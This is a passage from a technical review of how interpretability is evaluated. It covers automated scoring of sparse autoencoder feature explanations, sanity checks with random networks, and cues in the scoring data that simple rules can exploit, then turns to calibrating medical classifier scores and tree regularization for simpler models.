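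where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts. If the changed text always makes the explanation four times as probable as the normal text does, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The test runs backward from the effect to the explanation, but a high score still means that the explanation fits what the change did.

A strong enough change can make almost any model repeat one word. This effect is easy to explain, but researchers learn little from it about the model's normal behavior. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between changes of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's probabilities for the next token. SAE features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look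 meaningless from their inputs may have a clear effect on the output.

Liu and colleagues compared explanations of features' inputs with explanations of their effects. Among 215 features with well-supported explanations of both, the two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7%. One feature is active on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped classify the explanations as the same or different, and someone else might draw that line elsewhere. Still, a developer who turned up the "progress" feature would not get the model to write about progress, even if the feature's explanation had scored well on detection.

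### What goes into the score

A balanced accuracy of 0.55 for a feature's explanation can have several causes, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The feature may not respond to anything coherent, the explainer may have missed a clear pattern, the scorer may have misapplied a good explanation, or the examples may have been unrepresentative.

The example texts given to the explainer can have a large effect on its explanation. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on "buffer", "buffet", "buff" and the name "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the texts with the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, and its explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it was given texts from the full range of activations, its explanation included the other words and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

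For a feature about food, the opposite happened. The strongest examples led to a clear explanation about meals and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Examples from the full range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Either feature could appear interpretable or uninterpretable, depending on how the researcher chose the examples.

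The choice of explainer seems to matter less once the model is good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B and those written by a person. Scores also depend on the scorer. A smaller scorer gives lower scores to the same explanations, and Claude gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama.

A researcher can learn something about the features by keeping the other three ingredients fixed, as Paulo and colleagues did when they compared SAE features with neurons. The SAE features scored much higher. Varying the explainer also helps. *DECODE* (2026) uses three explanations for each of 16,384 features and gives each explanation three scores. If two explanations score well and the third scores badly, the feature is probably interpretable and the third explanation is poor. If all three score badly, the cause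 is unclear.

Published scores rarely share all these settings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how each major SAE paper adapted the method. For example, SAEBench, a set of standard tests, uses GPT-4o mini as a judge for a kind of detection. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), such choices cause more of the variation in scores than differences between SAE designs do.

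### Finding the odd one out

Features can also be scored without explanations, which simplifies the measurement. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if no one can put the difference into words. The score then does not depend on an explainer or its prompt.

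Their main test is intruder detection. A rater sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that does not. The four active texts have marks on their active tokens, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four active texts in each question come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can show whether weak activations make as much sense as strong ones.

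Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They picked the right text 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more questions about the same features, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. They generally scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

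This is a better comparison than the earlier one with ratings, because the people and the language model did the same task. But the people had designed the test, and they usually answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. With ten questions, a feature that a rater can pick out 64% of the time on average will often score between 50% and 80%. This noise tends to lower correlations, so the true agreement may be higher than 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two humans agreed with each other at 0.87, and Claude agreed with one of them at 0.86 and the other at 0.69.

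Even when no language model explains the features, the choice of model that scores them matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the humans'.

When Paulo and Belrose compared several methods on the same features, language-model intruder detection, which uses no explanation, matched the human scores about as well as fuzzing did. Its correlation with them was 0.75, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and only 0.48 for detection. Intruder detection measures the feature more directly, but it does not produce a label and cannot check an existing one.

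Paulo and Belrose also tested a less compute-intensive method, which uses a small model to turn texts into lists of numbers. It measures whether texts that activate a feature are closer to each other than to texts that do not. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42 with the unmodified model and at 0.78 after extra training. The training used features that scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the method may favor some of the same kinds of features as those tests.

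In a variation on the intruder test, all five texts activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. If features were either on or off and each stood for one thing, that text should be indistinguishable from the others. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating text from among four of the most strongly activating ones 51% of the time, so at least some features seem to change meaning as their activation rises. An explanation based on strongly activating texts can therefore describe those texts correctly but be wrong about the rest.

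### Similar texts that leave a feature silent

A label may describe every text that activates a feature and still be too broad. Suppose a feature activates only on harmful requests, but on just a tenth of them. The label "harmful requests" would look right to anyone who saw only the active texts. Checking random inactive texts is unlikely to reveal the problem, because few of them are harmful requests.

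EleutherAI had tried a version of this check called generation scoring, in which a language model writes ten texts that fit an explanation and the score is the number that activate the feature. Many explanations failed, but a failure could mean either that the explanation was too broad or that the feature was unreliable.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using an explanation. They give a language model 15 texts that activate the feature and ask for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a written explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were often too general.

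They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the auto-interpretability score. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people real examples for a feature along with one more text, without revealing where it came from. The raters called 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

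The figures cover only common features that do not depend on much context. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and excluded almost 80% of them, either because they had too few examples or because they stopped activating when the texts were shortened. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, with 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not activate because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead.

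A feature with low sensitivity may be defective, or it may respond to a real difference between the new texts and the originals that neither the raters nor the language model noticed. The human check cannot rule out the second possibility, because it measures only whether the texts look alike to people. Either way, someone who relies on the feature's label to find harmful requests will miss some of them.

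## Checks on automatic scores: random networks and rules that ignore the explanation

Features of a network that has learned nothing can still be easy to explain, and a simple rule can do well on some of the scoring tests without using the explanation. A high auto-interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned something recognizable or that the explanation describes it, although researchers usually take it as a sign of both.

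### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs by randomizing the network, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They made two more versions by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, while the other randomized those too.

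They also needed a case in which explanations should fail, so they kept the trained network but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise. The network therefore received a different input each time the same word appeared.

The researchers trained SAEs at several depths in each network and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B explained the features and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control's scores stayed near chance.

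A random network can score this well because it still treats each word consistently. Suppose a token's embedding $x$ is a sum of a few items from a large set, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few items are active as before, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that a random nonlinear network could preserve this structure and perhaps even make its input sparser. They don't know which of these effects matters more in Pythia.

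The features were mostly simple. One from a randomized network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation of it, nouns for people or entities with authority over something, was poor. Other features were active on "papers", "trainers" or "small".

To measure this simplicity, the researchers computed how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$ in the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

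$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, but in the randomized ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and high scores. In the randomized networks, explanations generally scored lower for features that responded to more tokens.

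*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzes 3.5 million features from five models and also reports that features for a single word and its variants are concentrated in the first layer. A random network apparently has such features at every depth.

### Where trained networks do score higher

Some researchers were not surprised by these results. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to score, because "active on this token" is easy for a language model to predict. The discussion also quotes a control from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer network with random weights. They found many single-token features, for words such as "span" and "file", but could not make much sense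 of the other features.

In that one-layer network, auto-interpretability scores did separate the trained version from the random one. Heap and colleagues likewise report relatively low scores for randomized versions of the smallest model they tested, but the gap between trained and randomized versions was narrower in larger models. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare, and an SAE is trained to find features that are rarely active. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

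Heap and colleagues' result is about averages, and an average over 100 features can hide a few complex ones among many that respond to single words. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network.

### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers tried three restrictions:

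- The frozen decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder could adjust each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- The frozen encoder kept its random weights, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each feature.

For the auto-interpretability test, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE and judged whether each of 100 texts would activate them. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would average 0.5. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen SAEs averaged 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

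The soft-frozen version is a weak baseline for that conclusion, because its directions are not very random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any particular useful direction $f$. The SAE can therefore choose

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and 0.6 to the useful direction. Two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has virtually no chance of matching a given meaningful one exactly, but it can still move a long way toward it.

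The encoder was also free to learn in this version. The auto-interpretability score depends only on which texts activate a feature, which makes freezing the encoder the stricter test. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7, so the score did distinguish them from ordinary SAE features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran two further tests that don't involve explanations. One checks whether a single feature can identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment. The other checks whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. Ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the restricted ones in 41 of 60 comparisons on these tests, so the paper's claim that the restricted SAEs "match" ordinary ones is too strong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

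### Readable features that the model never uses

A feature can be real and easy to read even if the model has not learned it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry patterns from the data whether or not the model uses them.

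For example, suppose many of the bank's applicants are young doctors with high incomes and large student debts. An SAE trained on the two products in the bank's formula, 2 × income and −3 × debt, might learn a feature for this group, and the label "young doctors" would predict its activation well. But the formula only adds the two products and doesn't use whether someone is a doctor.

On this view, the scores from random networks are accurate, because the explanation "the word papers" does predict when the feature is active, but they are not evidence of something the network learned.

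A reader of the Apollo post suggested changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. This is a better test of what the model uses, but it has the same weakness if it allows too much freedom in choosing which features to change. In Korznikov's editing test, a program learns which feature activations to copy from one word to another. Copying the right ones from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its residents speak French. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73, ordinary ones 0.72, and even fixed random directions about 0.56. Because the program can select many features together, a high score does not show that any one of them has a clear meaning.

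### Counting marks

Random networks test whether a score depends on what the model has learned. In a study published in December 2026, Chen tested whether a score depends on the explanation by looking for explanation-free rules, which use only how a test item was built and ignore both the explanation and the text.

Most of the data came from Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Chen sampled 500 features, with 1,001 runs by language-model scorers. The scorers' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens reached 0.969.

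The rule works because the program that builds the items marks active and inactive texts differently. In an active text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. An inactive text has no activations to use, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of tokens with any activation in the active texts, rounded up.

Suppose that in each active text, a feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" and 1 on "don't". The program marks only "stop" there, because 1 is below the 30% threshold. But two tokens are active, so every inactive text gets two marks. Anyone who knows this can answer every item correctly by counting the marks. In one of Chen's real examples, all 20 active texts had one mark and all 5 inactive ones had two. Across the GPT-2 runs, active texts averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6.

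The rule scored 0.969 partly because Chen gave it the number of marks on the inactive texts. A version without this information answers "yes" whenever an item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this version after seeing the data, and therefore preregistered it and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma 2, with only 27 runs, its advantage was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

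Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code. The order of the items depends on the number of marks, and the rebuilt order matched the stored one in all 2,030 runs Chen checked. This is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the code it used.

Repeating the test under different conditions would not reveal the problem, because a cue present in every version of the test does not make the scores vary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is a study of this kind, so it cannot detect such a cue, although it found very low reliability for fuzzing when the source of the texts changed. Agreement was 0.08 for one small model, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

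### Position and order

Other scoring data had different cues. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long and usually centered on the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of active texts. A rule that answers "yes" when the ninth token is marked reached 0.979 on fuzzing. For simulation, predicting 1 on the ninth token and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. EleutherAI's current program does not center the texts by default, but it always marks one particular position in inactive texts, and a rule that checks this position reached 0.978.

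The files for OpenAI's top-and-random sets for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting 1 for those five texts and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which were made without seeing this order. The comparison shows how high a score can be without any information about individual tokens.

Chen separates the two sources of a simulation score with the identity

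$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share of variation in the real activations that lies between texts is $v$, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each text's average activation at every token in that text would score $\sqrt{v}$. This score averaged 0.288 for the OpenAI neurons, well above GPT-4's score.

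### Whether language models use the cues

A language model may not follow a rule even if the rule outscores it. To check whether the model does, Chen gave each inactive text the marks of an active text of the same length, left everything else unchanged, and scored the items again.

| Balanced accuracy | Original marks | Matched marks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.969 | 0.499 |
| Middle-token rule | 0.979 | 0.494 |
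| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The rules' scores dropped to chance, while Llama's fell by only 0.001, so Llama evidently did not rely on the number or position of the marks. Other scorers may rely on them. In the stored runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active items 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, though such items may also be harder. Google has since retired that model, so Chen could not rescore it.

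Matching the marks removes the cues they contain, but a language model might still reject an inactive item because the marked words seem arbitrary, whatever the explanation is. Giving the scorer another feature's explanation tests for this directly.

### Shuffled explanations

Chen ran this test for simulation on new texts without the position cue. For each of 49 features, Chen took about five active passages and five random ones from the web, each 64 tokens long, and let the strongest activation fall anywhere in the active passages. The middle-token rule now scored 0.003.

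The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Both models were therefore using the explanations. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from predictions within texts, where knowing which passages are active does not help.

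Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's original snippets. Text length, rather than the position cue, seems to explain much of the difference. In a further experiment on 43 features, shortening the texts from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centering them on the strongest activation lowered it by 0.006.

Chen also trained a small model on the original snippets to predict activations. With explanations it reached a correlation of 0.526, and an identical model trained without them reached 0.438. On those snippets, a scorer can reach most of the higher correlation without the explanations.

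### Levels and rankings

Researchers often care more about which feature or SAE scores higher than about the scores themselves. A cue that raised all scores equally would not change these rankings. Jev ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on the original snippets and the new texts (rank correlation 0.732). By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the test did not show that the cue changed the ranking.

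Chen also examined a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the one with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than the one with 16,000. The counting rule favored the smaller SAE by almost the same amount, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed the published gap. Llama's scores did not reproduce that gap. They slightly favored the smaller SAE, by an amount that could be chance, and matching the marks changed the difference by only 0.004.

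Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data reveals little about the explanation, but that the results do not show published orderings of features or SAEs to be wrong. The results do not confirm those orderings either. Chen also planted a position cue in the new texts, which raised Jev's scores but barely reordered the features, so it is still unclear whether the ranking test would detect a cue that did reorder them.

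The study recommends four checks for anyone who publishes such scores:

1. Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score, on the same items.
2. Cut texts at random positions around the activation, and include the special token that marks the start of a text when computing activations.
3. Draw the marks for inactive texts from the same distribution as those for active texts.
4. Report the within-text part of every simulation score.

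Leaving out the start token made the data unusable. The first ordinary token then accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the start token was included.

A feature from a randomized network could pass all four checks. If it is active only on "papers", the correct explanation will predict its activations within each text and a shuffled explanation will not. Finding out whether the network learned the feature requires a separate comparison with a random network. Heap and colleagues recommend this comparison as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

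## Improving small models: probability scales and shorter decision paths

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show whether training changed what the network's features represent. Improvement-based assessment similarly compares a model with and without a deliberate change, to find out whether the change made it easier to understand. The two versions should otherwise be identical. The researcher should also use a measure other than the one the designer optimized, and report what the change made worse, usually accuracy. Three early studies tried to make small models more interpretable, but none fully meets these requirements.

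### From arbitrary scores to probabilities

The only improvement study in Zhang's survey comes from the US Food and Drug Administration. Diagnostic software often gives each patient a score on an arbitrary scale. A patient who scores 90 is more likely to be ill than one who scores 55, but a doctor cannot tell from the scores how likely either illness is. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of converting such scores to probabilities.

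A score can be judged on its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score separates sick patients from healthy ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being sick, about 30 of them will be sick.

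The simplest of the three methods fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$, to patients whose diagnosis is known:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Ay + B}}$$

Here $y$ is the raw score. With $A = -0.04$ and $B = 3$, three patients would get the probabilities in the middle column.

| Raw score | Probability if half of all patients are ill | Probability if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
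| 90 | 65% | 9% |
| 55 | 31% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.6% |

Suppose the patients who scored 90 and 20 are sick and the one who scored 55 is healthy. The sick patient has the higher score in one of the two possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. The conversion keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.5. The doctor gets a more meaningful number, but the model is no better at telling these patients apart.

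Better calibration need not reduce discrimination. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly calibrated model can have any AUC between 0.5 and 1. Some researchers had believed otherwise, a view that goes back to a 1992 argument that no perfectly calibrated model can have an AUC above 0.83. Chen and colleagues point out that this argument assumes every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common among patients.

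The AUC is certain to stay the same only if different scores always get different probabilities. Another of the three methods, isotonic regression, produces a staircase instead of a smooth curve, so it can give different scores the same probability. In the paper's worked example with ten patients, those who scored 12, 18 and 20 all get a probability of one third. If ties count as half, the AUC for these ten patients rises from 0.79 to 0.88. This increase comes from fitting the steps to the same ten patients, not from the model becoming better at finding disease.

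Chen and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. Isotonic regression had the largest errors at every sample size. The smooth curve did best when its assumptions about the data held, and a third method, which makes weaker assumptions, was a reasonable compromise. The researchers also applied all three to software that looks for lung nodules in CT scans, using 360 nodules and 2,314 false detections. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a nodule, 0 for a false detection). All three methods scored about 0.06. Giving every detection the same 13% probability, the overall share of nodules, would have scored about 0.12.

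A Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. In one of Chen's simulations, even the true probabilities scored 0.18 rather than 0, because a patient with a 30% chance of disease turns out to be either ill or healthy. The score is easy to misread as a measure of calibration alone, and *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of brain tumors that uses the same kind of smooth curve, describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration.

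Calibrated probabilities also depend on how common the disease is. If half of the patients used to fit the curve were ill but only 5% of a clinic's patients are, the probabilities need to be rescaled:

$$P_{\text{clinic}} = \frac{\kappa P}{(\kappa - 1)P + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{odds of disease in the clinic}}{\text{odds of disease in the sample}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is 1/19, which gives the right-hand column of the table. The correction assumes that sick patients' scores have the same distribution in both places, and that healthy patients' scores do too. Rescaling does not change the order of the patients, so nobody can tell from the AUC whether it was done. A doctor who reads 65% when the true figure is 9% may be worse off than one who reads an arbitrary score, because nobody would mistake an arbitrary score for a probability.

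The study tested whether the probabilities were accurate and showed when discrimination is preserved. It assumed that doctors understand a probability better than a raw score, but did not test this with doctors.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a related assumption with laypeople. In one of two experiments, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the average gap between the forecasts and how often it rained from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but this alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. Decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the displayed numbers to offset the way people misjudge probabilities. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example,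 the system should display 90% when the true chance is 80%. People reported about the same trust in the model for every version.

This doesn't refute Chen's assumption, because all of Nizri's participants saw probabilities. Replacing an arbitrary score with a probability is a bigger change and might help more. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of software for diagnosing ear infections, recommends comparing clinicians' performance with and without assistance. In one study it cites, ten trainee specialists classified 71 eardrum images before and after seeing a model's prediction, and their accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.0%. A similar study could test Chen's assumption by showing clinicians raw scores for some cases and probabilities for others.

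### Training a network that a short tree can imitate

Calibration changes only how a model's output is expressed. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the model itself, by training neural networks so that a short decision tree could imitate them. They call the method tree regularization. It measures a network's complexity in three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
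2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions and prune branches that don't improve it.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each example, and take the average.

The result is the average path length. If a tree for the bank's model settles 60 of 100 applications with one question and the other 40 with three, its average path length is 1.8. If only five applications needed three questions, the average would be 1.1, though the tree's depth would still be 3. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the total size of the tree because a few unusual cases may need long branches that most people never follow.

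Training then minimizes

$$\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

where the loss penalizes wrong predictions, $W$ is the network's weights, $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, and the training program has to calculate how each adjustment would affect the total. It can't do this for path length, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally changes it abruptly. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. These estimates change smoothly, so the training program can use them in place of the real value. The small network learns from the main network's recent weights and their true path lengths. Because these examples are scarce early on, the researchers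 added random sets of weights and weights from separately trained networks.

They tested the method on hospital patients with sepsis, on people receiving treatment for HIV, and on recorded speech, where the network had to detect consonants such as "b" and "g" that stop the flow of air. These are the results for speech:

| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
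| Network, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Network, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Network, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
| Network, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| Decision tree trained directly on the data | 0.867 | 59.2 |

Wu and colleagues write that their models are easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". That is fair if the comparison is with standard penalties on the size of the weights, which gave AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 lower at path lengths of 20 to 30. But the loss is considerable compared with the network without a penalty. At a path length of 25, the maximum the researchers consider manageable by hand, the AUC is about 0.1 lower, and it collapses at slightly shorter path lengths.

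A milder penalty can shorten decision paths without lowering AUC. For a sepsis network that predicted five outcomes, one setting cut the combined path length from 94 to 61, while the AUC for predicting the need for a ventilator rose from 0.878 to 0.881. Cutting the path length to 26 reduced that AUC to 0.675.

A path of 25 questions is also unlikely to be easy for people to follow. Following it takes 77 operations by Slack's method of counting, and Slack's participants became less accurate on decision trees as the number of operations rose.

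The person also follows the tree, while the network makes the predictions. Wu and colleagues report that fidelity, the rate at which the two agree, ranged from 81% for hospital deaths among sepsis patients to 93% for several other outcomes. A doctor who followed the mortality tree without a mistake would still get the network's prediction wrong for about one patient in five. Even the higher figures are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the fidelity of a tree that always gives the network's most common answer.

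Results were encouraging on artificial data for which the researchers knew the correct rule. With a strong penalty, the tree checked the inputs that mattered, and seven of ten training runs produced exactly the same tree. The trees varied widely from run to run when the penalty was weak.

The evidence from people is informal. A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The mortality tree looked wrong because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some patients with organ failure. Noticing such problems is useful, but nobody measured how well doctors could predict the network's output, or whether they did better with the penalized network than with the original. The main evidence that the networks became more interpretable is their shorter path length, which the training was designed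 to reduce.

A complex task may have no single tree that is both short and faithful to the network. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) therefore divide the cases into regions that experts already recognize, such as surgical and cardiac patients, and fit a tree for each. They penalize only the region with the longest average path. When they penalized the sum of the path lengths instead, training could reduce the sum by giving everyone in one region the same answer.

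On a small artificial dataset with some wrong labels, a network without a penalty had 83% accuracy and an average path length of 17.9. The regional penalty shortened the average path to 8.2 and raised accuracy to 93%. Simplifying a model can improve it if the extra complexity came from fitting errors in the data. An intensive-care doctor who looked at nine of the regional trees for sepsis liked the division by severity and suggested changes, but this was again a consultation rather than an experiment.

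### Choosing a model by how fast people can use it

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, replaced the computed penalty with measurements of people. In statistics, a prior is a preference among models that a researcher adds to the evidence from the data. Here the preference was for models whose output people could predict quickly. If $\text{RT}$ is the average time people take to predict a model's answer for an input, the model's score on that input is

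$$\text{score} = \text{maximum allowed time} - \text{RT}$$

and zero if they take longer than the maximum.

Testing every model on people would be far too expensive, so the researchers first trained 500 decision trees for each dataset and kept only those above a minimum accuracy. For telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, the minimum was 95%, and the best trees reached 100%. For predicting from census data who earned more than $50,000, the minimum was 80%, and the best accuracy was 83%. Whichever tree they then chose could be at most five percentage points less accurate than the best one for mushrooms, and three for the census.

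People then took a quiz of eight questions about one tree. A statistical model used their response times to estimate how long other trees would take, based on their similarity to the trees already tested, and selected the next tree to test. After ten rounds, average response times had fallen on both datasets. The mushroom search had settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the census search on trees that used the fewest inputs. The search program was not given these proxies, so they provide a separate check on its results.

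If this difference is real, no single proxy is right for every dataset, and a penalty on path length would have picked the wrong tree for the census data. The researchers also ran simulations in which they treated one proxy as the truth and optimized another. The best model by the first proxy could rank very badly by the second. Measuring the right proxy on a few examples often worked better than measuring the wrong one precisely.

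But the evidence from people is weak, because only seven machine learning researchers took the census quizzes and nine took the mushroom ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each person also took every quiz in a run, so practice could have made them faster. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person's average time changed by only about two seconds. A stronger test would give the first and last trees to new people in random order. It would also show whether the chosen tree is easier for people whose times weren't used to select it.

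The researchers had first tried workers on Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with a medium average path length, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with a long one. This suggests that the effect of path length can be small compared with the differences between people. It doesn't show that path length is irrelevant, because the uncertainty was about two to three seconds either way.

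### Simplifying one model step by step

Later experiments have not always compared models. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and inferred which move a decision tree would make. They saw only one model, to keep the task simple, so their accuracy can show whether people can follow that tree, but not whether it is easier to follow than the alternatives.

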